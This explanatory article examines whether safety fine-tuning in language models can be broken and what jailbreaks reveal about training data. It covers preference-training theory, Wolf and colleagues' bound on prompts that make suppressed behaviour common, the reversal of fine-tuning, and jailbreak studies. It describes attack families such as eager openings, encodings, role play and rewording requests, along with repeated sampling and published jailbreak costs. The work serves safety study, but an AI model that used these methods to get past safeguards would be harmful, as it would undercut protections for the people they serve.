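# Can safety fine-tuning be broken, and does a broken model represent its training data?

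## Safety fine-tuning, and the difference between worst-case and typical behaviour

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, its training corpus, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. At this stage it is called a base model. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse and to behave acceptably is called safety fine-tuning, and the result is a safety-tuned model.

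Attackers can often get around safety fine-tuning. A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-tuned model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Other attacks get a model to recite passages from its training data. People tend to conclude from such successes both that safety fine-tuning can be broken and that breaking it reveals an underlying model that resembles its training data. The first conclusion is about the worst behaviour an attacker can get from a model, while the second is about the model's typical behaviour, so evidence for the first may be very weak evidence for the second.

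### From predicting words to refusing requests

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; 50 tokens come to roughly 38 English words. In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token at each position in the corpus. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives a probability for a whole passage:

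P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A base model is an estimate of a probability distribution over texts like those in its training corpus. Running it samples from that distribution, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can get different answers. A passage repeated often enough in the corpus may become so probable that the model reproduces it word for word. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, call this in some respects unsurprising, since the training objective rewards it.

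"The internet" is an imprecise description of a model's training data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages fetched by OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, some users' conversations with its products, and synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also filtered the data for quality and safety. The summary does not separate pretraining data from the data used in later stages, so it is hard to tell how much of the synthetic text was used in pretraining. To the extent that it was, a model that faithfully resembled its pretraining data would partly resemble older safety-tuned models.

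A base model is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning deals with this. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, with the same kind of objective as before:

loss = − average over examples of Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response the model should imitate. The simplest refusal training changes only the examples. Developers mix ordinary examples with ones that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

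Learning from human preferences trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly rather than to predict text. *RISA* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. The developers first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations. People then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. From this stage on, reciting a training document does not necessarily get a high score.

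Newer safety training still has a supervised stage and a reinforcement stage, but the reward is more fine-grained. *RISA* notes that too much safety data makes models refuse harmless prompts, and a reward that counts only refusals also encourages this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity and rewards outputs that comply with the policy for being helpful, so a model can give the harmless part of an answer. All of these methods work on outputs, and none directly checks what the weights still hold. Theorists have formal accounts of why a behaviour can survive training that only discourages it.

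Deployed products add more safeguards around the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system as it runs, and detection of abuse after the fact. A classifier that checks the model's text and blocks some of it is called an output filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two products use the same weights. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with strict filters in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards also exists during development.

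Even without filters, "the model" can mean the weights alone or the weights with standing instructions placed before the user's message. Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests in seven languages to Fable 5.1 and counted the replies that did not help with the harm. With the same weights, the rate was 94.67% without standing instructions and 99.53% with the ones Anthropic uses on its own chat site. Anthropic grades this test harshly, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. A report that somebody "broke Claude" could concern the weights alone, the weights with instructions, or the product with its filters, and only the first is a direct test of safety fine-tuning.

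### What "breakable" and "representative" claim

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability p(x) of an input x as the probability that a sampled answer to x shows a given behaviour, such as giving working instructions for making a toxic gas.

To call a model breakable is to make a claim about the worst case: some input within an attacker's budget produces the forbidden output. If the attacker sends n inputs and gets one answer to each, the chance of at least one success is

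1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

when the answers are independent. The budget is part of the claim. It may consist of queries, money, computing power or access to the weights, and a model that withstands a hundred messages from a stranger may fall at once to someone who can retrain it. A single verified success settles that a model is breakable at that budget. A failed search settles much less, because a better attacker might have found something.

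Calling a model representative of something is a claim about its typical behaviour, meaning an average of its answers over ordinary inputs. Establishing that claim requires a sample of inputs and a reason to consider them ordinary, so a single output is not enough, however shocking it is.

OpenAI distinguishes worst-case from typical behaviour in its tests. In the hardest jailbreak test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an adaptive attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. For a separate, fixed set of jailbreaks, the company warns that its older models' scores are "not representative of performance on real production traffic", because it chose prompts designed to beat those models. The same caution applies to the figures in *Path to Astra*, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests and its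 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Sol's score does not show that it helped with two in five of the malicious requests it received from the public.

Evaluators distinguish between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do, in the informal wording of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compare a model's behaviour on inputs designed to elicit a behaviour with its behaviour on inputs not designed for that purpose, and also condense the comparison into a score. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add that the two differ mathematically. They say more capability can only help on a task, whereas a propensity has an ideal range, and a model can fail by having too much or too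 little of it. Refusal fits this description well, since the standing instructions that cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies also raised its refusals of harmless requests from none to 0.34%.

At large scale, ordinary use can produce worst-case behaviour. A safety test might use a few thousand queries, while Jones and colleagues put the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary queries would almost certainly be missed by the test, then happen a thousand times in every billion queries. To forecast such failures, they measure how likely each query in a small set is to elicit the behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Rare failures are therefore partly predictable from ordinary sampling and can occur without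 an attacker.

### Three senses of "representative of the training data"

The phrase hides three different claims, and a model could satisfy any one of them without the others.

A model represents its training data most literally when its output copies text from the corpus. Nasr and colleagues count a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens match exactly. They say that this excludes other things people mean by memorisation, such as knowing that Paris is the capital of France or reproducing a style of writing. Copying is the easiest kind of representation to check, at least when the corpus is public, because a computer can search for the string.

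In a second, statistical sense, a model represents its training data if its answers have the same mix of opinions, tone and variety as the corpus. If 30% of the corpus's writers on some question take one side, about 30% of the model's answers should too, and rude, dull or badly spelled answers should be as common as such writing is in the corpus. People usually mean this when they call a chatbot a mirror of the internet. A model could match the mix perfectly without ever repeating a sentence from the corpus, while a model that recites whole licence agreements on request could fail to match it because it answers every other question in the same polite register.

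In the weakest sense, a model represents its training data if it retains the corpus's information, so that the right input can bring out a fact, a procedure or an ugly point of view. Nearly every useful model does this, since retaining information is much of the point of pretraining. A chemist who has read extremist pamphlets also retains their contents, but that doesn't make her representative of them in any stronger sense. A successful jailbreak is good evidence that the model retained the information or can work it out afresh, but a claim about the mix of material in the corpus needs further argument.

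### How a model can refuse 999 times in 1,000 and still break

Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request with a refusal 999 times out of 1,000, so that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001. Somebody who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. Now let an attacker ask 5,000 times, and suppose that the attempts are independent. All of them fail with probability 0.999^5000, which is about 0.0067. The chance of at least one success is therefore

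1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. Even odds take only 693 attempts. The attacker should expect about five successes and 4,995 refusals, and both descriptions of this model are accurate: it breaks almost surely under that budget, and it refuses almost always.

Something like this happens with real models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without rewording them or using a jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, all 50 succeeded at least once by a crude criterion, that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, and half did by a stricter AI judge's assessment. They call this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The 50% is probably too high, because some of the successful answers were incoherent or off the subject,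 and picking the worst of 100 answers favours those the judge wrongly counted as successes.

That figure is an attack success rate, which here counts the requests that drew at least one harmful answer. Twenty-five harmful answers out of 5,000, or 0.5%, would be enough to produce it if each came from a different request.

Assuming that attempts are independent is convenient but usually wrong, mainly because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose one request in 100 succeeds with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other 99 never succeed. The average is still 0.001, but 5,000 attempts at each will break one request out of 100, while the simple formula predicts about 99. Averaging over unequal requests can never give a higher success rate than the formula gives for the average p, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises.

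Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this in jailbreak data on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, covering 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt taken alone, the simple formula held, and the remaining chance of failure shrank exponentially with the number of attempts k. Averaged over prompts, success mostly rose far more slowly, with

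−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

for constants a and b that depend on the model. With b = 0.5, for instance, an attacker who is already close to complete success must quadruple the attempts to halve the remaining shortfall. The cause is a tail of prompts with tiny success probabilities, which hold out long after the rest have fallen. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, since every prompt broke within the budget, and its average rose faster.

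Anthropic's system card reports a test of repeated attacks on a current model, Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched on. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, so the results bear on repeated attempts in general and not on refusals in particular. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would be 1 − 0.997^200, or about 45%. The attacker would then succeed in about 18 scenarios on average, but it succeeded in seven.

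The simple formula can also understate the danger, because some attackers learn from earlier attempts. Those in OpenAI's hardest test read each answer and change their approach, so their fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance of success than their first. Defences can adapt too. OpenAI makes its model's refusals stricter for accounts it has flagged as high risk, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The 99.3% figure illustrates how much the worst case can differ from the typical case, but it is a poor forecast for any particular attacker.

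### Two readings of a broken model

There is decent evidence that safety fine-tuning is a thin, or at least fragile, cover over the pretrained model, but this evidence doesn't show whether what lies underneath is a model of the internet. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens and builds nearly everything the model knows, while later training uses far less data to change how it behaves. The 5% figure for refusal examples fits this picture, and so does the way refusals give way under repetition alone. Nasr and colleagues concluded from their attacks on ChatGPT that its later training had hidden memorised text without removing it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined the internals of three mid-sized models after three kinds of refusal training. No kind produced refusals that depended on more than a few fragile components, while also preserving general ability and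 remaining correctable with small edits.

On the opposing view, a forced failure is weak evidence of what the model is normally like, because an attacker who searches thousands of inputs for one that works has selected an unusual input. Barmina and colleagues go further and argue that when two models both rarely show some behaviour in ordinary use, but one shows it often under attack, that one is the better evidence of a low propensity. It can clearly produce the behaviour and mostly doesn't, while the other may be unable to. On this view, a successful jailbreak of a model that nearly always refuses can even count in favour of its ordinary character. The weakness of this view is its notion of "ordinary", since a model with a billion users receives many strange inputs without anyone attacking it, and how it responds to them is also part of its character.

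Under each reading, the information is still there and attackers can reach it. The readings differ on what the model produces once its refusals are gone. A helpful-only model has no refusals, but it is still an assistant. It answers the question in an orderly way and in complete sentences, and most of the web isn't written like that. If safety fine-tuning covers a model of the internet, removing the fine-tuning should bring back the corpus's mix of voices, or long stretches of its text. If the result is the same assistant, now willing to help with anything, the attack has removed a habit of refusing and we have learned little about the training data.

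## What theory says about suppressed behaviour

Preference training usually rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving far from the model it started as. Theorists have calculated that ideal training with this penalty makes an unwanted answer rarer but never removes it. Researchers have also studied how a prompt could make the rare answer common again, and whether a model's weights tend to return to their earlier state.

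### What the penalty leaves behind

Call the starting model the reference model, and write π_ref(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Training searches for a new model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets the price of such changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

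π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, and the normaliser Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out a compact version. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

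The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every answer that had a non-zero probability keeps one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for any finite set of options. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels the normaliser:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the answers keep their old ratio.

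If 10% of the reference model's answers to a request are harmful, and harmless answers earn 10β more reward, training lowers the odds of a harmful answer from 1/9 to (1/9) × e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 200,000. Somebody repeating the request would need about 137,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing one. If a tenth of the harmful answers originally gave working instructions and the rest were vague, and the reward did not distinguish between them, a tenth of the remaining harmful answers would still give working instructions. In this idealised case, training has made harmful answers rare without changing the proportion that give working instructions, which is close to what people mean when they call safety fine-tuning a cover.

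Preference training suppresses behaviour of the reference model, which is usually not the base model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the reference model as the model after supervised fine-tuning, which has already learned to write like an assistant. Recovering the relative probabilities it gave to different responses would therefore not restore the mix of voices in the training corpus. Preference training changes these probabilities on purpose where rewards differ. For example, Rafailov and colleagues want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers.

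Survival at a non-zero probability is also a very weak property. Language models give every possible token at least a small probability, so almost any text has a non-zero probability, as it would under a program that picks letters at random. The formula alone does not determine how often harmful answers appear, because that depends on the reward gap. With a gap of 100β instead of 10β, the harmful share would be about 4 in 10⁴⁵, and nobody would ever see such an answer by repeating the request.

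Even the weak property depends on the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. A strict yes-or-no rule, such as never producing a curse word, also gives forbidden answers a probability of exactly zero in theory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model of training. In that model, any positive penalty makes the share of bad answers settle strictly between 0 and 1, while training without a penalty can drive it to 0 or 1.

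The preserved ratios are an idealisation too, because real training may never reach π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards only mark answers as valid or invalid, β is small and the network cannot represent the ideal solution, training tends to concentrate on a narrow set of valid answers. Equally rewarded answers would then lose their old ratio. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping the training early. The derivation gives a reason to expect suppressed answers to persist, but it is a poor guide to how often they appear in any particular product.

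### How a prompt can make a rare behaviour common

The figure of 1 in 200,000 applies to one fixed request, but an attacker can change the request. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study this by treating a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

The starting weight α is small in a well-trained model. Once the model has read a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives new odds for the ill-behaved part:

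odds after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved part therefore increases that part's weight, so the model's next sentence is more likely to come from it.

Suppose the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.7) times as likely under that part as under the rest. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part have grown by a factor of eⁿ. They become even at n = ln(999,999) ≈ 13.8, so 14 sentences are enough to give it more than half the weight, and after 20 sentences it has 99.8%. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer at the start, the attacker would need only seven more sentences.

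The theorem itself uses a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It assumes that the ill-behaved part has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. It also assumes that in text written by the ill-behaved part, each new sentence favours that part by more than d on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, but it has nothing to do with the penalty above.) Then there is a prompt of

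(1/d) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any positive ε.

Common defences make this prompt longer but don't rule it out. If the provider samples n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/d more sentences, which is fewer than seven for a thousand answers when d = 1. Standing instructions lengthen the prompt in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker must write more text overall. Wolf and colleagues also show, under a further assumption about how much the evidence varies, that most sufficiently long texts sampled from the ill-behaved part would work, so the attacker would not need to find a specific string.

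Like an attacker working on somebody else's model, the researchers could not sample from the model's ill-behaved part, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to write disagreeable statements and fed its text to the original chat model. From the fitted curves, they predicted that the original would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which is roughly what happened. Standing instructions delayed this by about one sentence. Across their experiments on the Llama family, the estimated starting weights ranged from about 1 in 66 million to 1 in 10 trillion, but d was between 5 and 20, so each sentence carried far more evidence than in the example above.

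For a model without safety fine-tuning, d was about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training may make a bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model that becomes disagreeable after three sentences may need many more before it gives dangerous instructions, and only attacks on actual safety-tuned models can measure how many.

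### Does the mixture describe real models?

The mixture equation assumes almost nothing, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The substantial assumptions are that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every prompt and that its text keeps providing evidence, at a steady rate, that it came from that part. The conclusion follows fairly directly from these two assumptions.

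Safety fine-tuning could weaken the evidence that hostile prompts provide for the ill-behaved part, because it trains models on exchanges in which a refusal follows a hostile request. If the well-behaved part learns to predict hostile text as the normal opening of such an exchange, the text is about equally likely under both parts. The likelihood ratio then stays near 1, and the weights on the two parts hardly move. The attacker would need text that rarely precedes a refusal, which is harder to write than hostile text. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies only to models in which the two parts remain distinguishable.

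*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for the mixture picture. The researchers trained small models on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the starting weights of the sources but not what the models had learned about each. Fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected texts had a larger effect on what they had learned. Compared with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version had a lower starting weight for unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples of such behaviour in the prompt, the estimated weight still approached its maximum.

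However, the Bayesian curve did not fit real models better than the alternatives. Its average error on seven instruction-tuned models was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but do not prove it.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found evidence against the idea that language models update by Bayes' rule when they learn from a prompt. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and is uncertain about the bias. If it updates by Bayes' rule, inventing further flips and reading them back should leave its prediction unchanged on average, because its own inventions contain no new information. They tested this on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models passed when they invented 25 flips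 but drifted more often when they invented 100. Several also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve and on a simple diagnosis task.

These were toy problems and the models are old. The result also does not contradict Wolf and colleagues' algebra, because their two parts can be any distributions over text and need not resemble coins. But it is evidence against picturing a model as a fixed set of characters whose weights a prompt adjusts by the rules of probability. Without that picture, there is less reason to expect each sentence to add a steady amount of evidence, so the estimates of prompt length are less reliable.

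Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists. It does not establish how often ordinary users would write one, because that depends on the users.

### A conditional distribution is not an average

Suppose that the 14-sentence prompt works. The text that follows is a sample from P(y | s), the distribution of continuations given that particular prompt. The model's typical behaviour is an average over prompts:

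average P(y) = Σₛ Q(s) × P(y | s)

Q(s) is the share of prompt s in the population of interest, such as the questions users send to a chatbot or the opening passages of documents in the corpus. A successful attack reveals one term of this sum, usually one with a tiny Q(s). In the example, the prompt raises the weight of the ill-behaved part from one millionth to more than half without changing the model.

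The distinction also applies to a base model that has learned its corpus perfectly. Given 14 sentences of Latin, it will probably continue in Latin, but that doesn't show that the corpus is mostly Latin. Given the opening of an extremist pamphlet, it should continue the pamphlet, even if such pamphlets make up a billionth of the corpus. Attackers choose prompts for their effect, so the continuations they get can't be used to estimate the mix of text in the corpus. That would require drawing prompts in proportion to their frequency in the corpus.

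Models combine and rearrange what they learn, so an attack can force out text unlike anything in the corpus. Wolf and colleagues encourage the view that the corpus must at least contain similar text when they suggest that the parts of the mixture could correspond to different sources of training text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of compounds and medical outcomes. They trained a small model on texts that said which compounds cause harm, but removed every text that started from a harmful outcome and named a compound to produce it. After refusal training, the model still gave the forbidden kind of answer in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the answer's opening words. It had learned which harms each compound causes and could work backwards from a harm to a compound. The attack therefore revealed something about the information in the corpus, even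 though no text there resembled the answers.

### The argument that tuned models drift back

Wolf and colleagues assume that the weights stay fixed. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model tends to return to its pretraining distribution when somebody trains it further. They call this elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a method of compressing text. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a text of probability p, so a text with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to predict text well is therefore the same as training it to compress text well. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set of safety data and D₃ a still smaller set that somebody adds later. If one model compresses all three together, the target probability of a text is an average weighted by size:

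p(text) = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

According to the theorem, as the further training data D₃ grows, the model's compression of the safety data D₂ changes faster than its compression of the pretraining data D₁, by a factor of the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force. Since pretraining data can outnumber safety data by many orders of magnitude, they conclude that a little further training will damage the safety behaviour long before it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

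The theorem's setting differs greatly from real fine-tuning. The theorem describes a model trained on all the data at once. Fine-tuning a finished model normally uses only the new data, so the training objective does not include the pretraining corpus. The proof also assumes that probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which the researchers call their main theoretical limitation.

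The paper's sign convention is also inconsistent. It defines the normalised compression rate so that a higher value means shorter codes, but then describes a lower value as better. The theorem shows the rate rising for both datasets, which by the paper's formula would mean that the model compresses both of them better, the opposite of forgetting. The inconsistency doesn't affect the ratio between the two changes, but the claim that the model moves back towards pretraining has to rest on the experiments.

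To test what they call resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three successive versions from each run. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002. Earlier versions may simply write more predictable answers, which would also lower the loss. Every saved version had already had some fine-tuning, so no comparison tested a return to the base model.

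Ji and colleagues' experiments on what they call rebound are more persuasive. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, which were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers in another, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when the order of training was reversed, so it is not specific to bad behaviour.

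These results show that a small amount of opposing data can quickly reverse a tuned behaviour in models of this kind. They are weaker evidence that the models return to their original distribution. The later training directly pushed the models towards negative text, so a falling score could reflect that training as much as a return to the old distribution. Ji and colleagues also report that the models with the most positive training ended up with the worst scores. A pull towards the same original distribution would explain why these models' scores fell faster, but not why they finished lower.

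The argument also does not establish how easily safety tuning can be reversed, which depends on which data is used as well as how much. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that reversion comes disproportionately from examples whose target answers differ most from the tuned model's predictions. Elasticity does not predict how often a deployed model will misbehave either, since ordinary conversations do not change its weights.

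*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests more directly whether a reversed model has returned to its starting point. The experiment trained models on positive film reviews for up to 1,024 steps, then reversed the training until their behaviour scores matched the base model's. If they had fully returned, they would have assigned positive reviews no more probability than the base model did. In one run, the base model's average log-probability per token was −3.000. The reversed models scored −2.893 after 128 steps of the original training and −2.874 after 1,024, so the 1,024-step model gave each token about 13% more probability, on average, than the base model. Models with more of the original training also relearned the positive behaviour faster. A reversed model can therefore match the base model on a behavioural test while retaining some effects of its fine-tuning.

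## Tests of refusals under attack

The theorems in the previous section guarantee that some prompt will bring out a suppressed behaviour, but not that anyone can find it easily. Since 2023, researchers have tested how hard it is to find such prompts by attacking safety-tuned models and counting how many attacks succeed. By 2026, the results ranged from breaking a model in a quarter of an hour with a prompt copied from social media to finding no reliable attack.

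### Why refusals fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use for why attacks on refusals work. One, which they call competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other two goals. For instance, if the prompt gets the model to begin its answer eagerly, a refusal becomes implausible, because texts that begin that way rarely turn into refusals. Wei and colleagues attribute this conflict partly to the training penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes safety training a compromise from the outset.

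The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does. A model may have learned from the web to read a text encoding that none of its refusal examples used. It then understands a harmful request written in that encoding and answers it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks from them and then removing the ingredient that was supposed to make them work. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered seven of the requests when told to begin with an eager opening, and two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered eight when forbidden to use the usual language of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. An encoding attack succeeded on 11 requests with GPT-4 but only one with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read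 the encoding. This evidence is indirect, since the companies had not disclosed how they trained the models, but it does show that a more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks.

Other kinds of attack include role play, false claims of authority, invented earlier conversations in which the model complied, and programs that rewrite a request until it works. Combinations tend to be stronger than single techniques. The best combination in *Jailbroken* succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3, and for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked. Those figures are now out of date. A more durable finding is that Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but was still vulnerable to other kinds. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of mismatched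 generalisation to combinations: a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

Refusals can also depend on how a request is worded in plain English. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is full of openly incriminating phrases that a real criminal would be unlikely to use. They had a language model rewrite the requests in neutral terms, with instructions to keep the aim and the details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. Some rewrites moved the request from the real world to an invented one, such as a game, which may have made some of those requests less harmful. Even if much of the increase comes from that, a low attack success rate on the original AdvBench is weak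 evidence that a model recognises harmful aims.

### Results from 2026

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested whether an attacker could find a reusable attack on leading models and how much it would cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers. There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Attacks that did well on small samples went on to the full set. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

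In July, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. The tester's 500 attacks included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. His attacks worked best on the same combinations of model and domain as the random ones, so his expertise mostly helped him better exploit weaknesses that the random attacks had already exposed.

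Even for the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues report no universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. It also puts the cost in cyber, Grok's weakest domain, at $24. That figure is total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so minor variations on one idea would count as separate jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak, allowing for near-duplicates, and got $206 for cyber.

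For the two strong models, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,000. The bound uses a standard rule that if none of n independent tries succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, that is 0.3%, so an attacker who draws attacks at random should expect to try at least 333 before finding one that works. The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched, and it is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing. It doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had already reported a break of Fable 5. That is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because a single success with one request would justify that headline but is far short of a universal jailbreak.

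FAR.AI's results for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, were much worse. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three attacks succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain. One attack took about 15 minutes, because it had already been published for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes.

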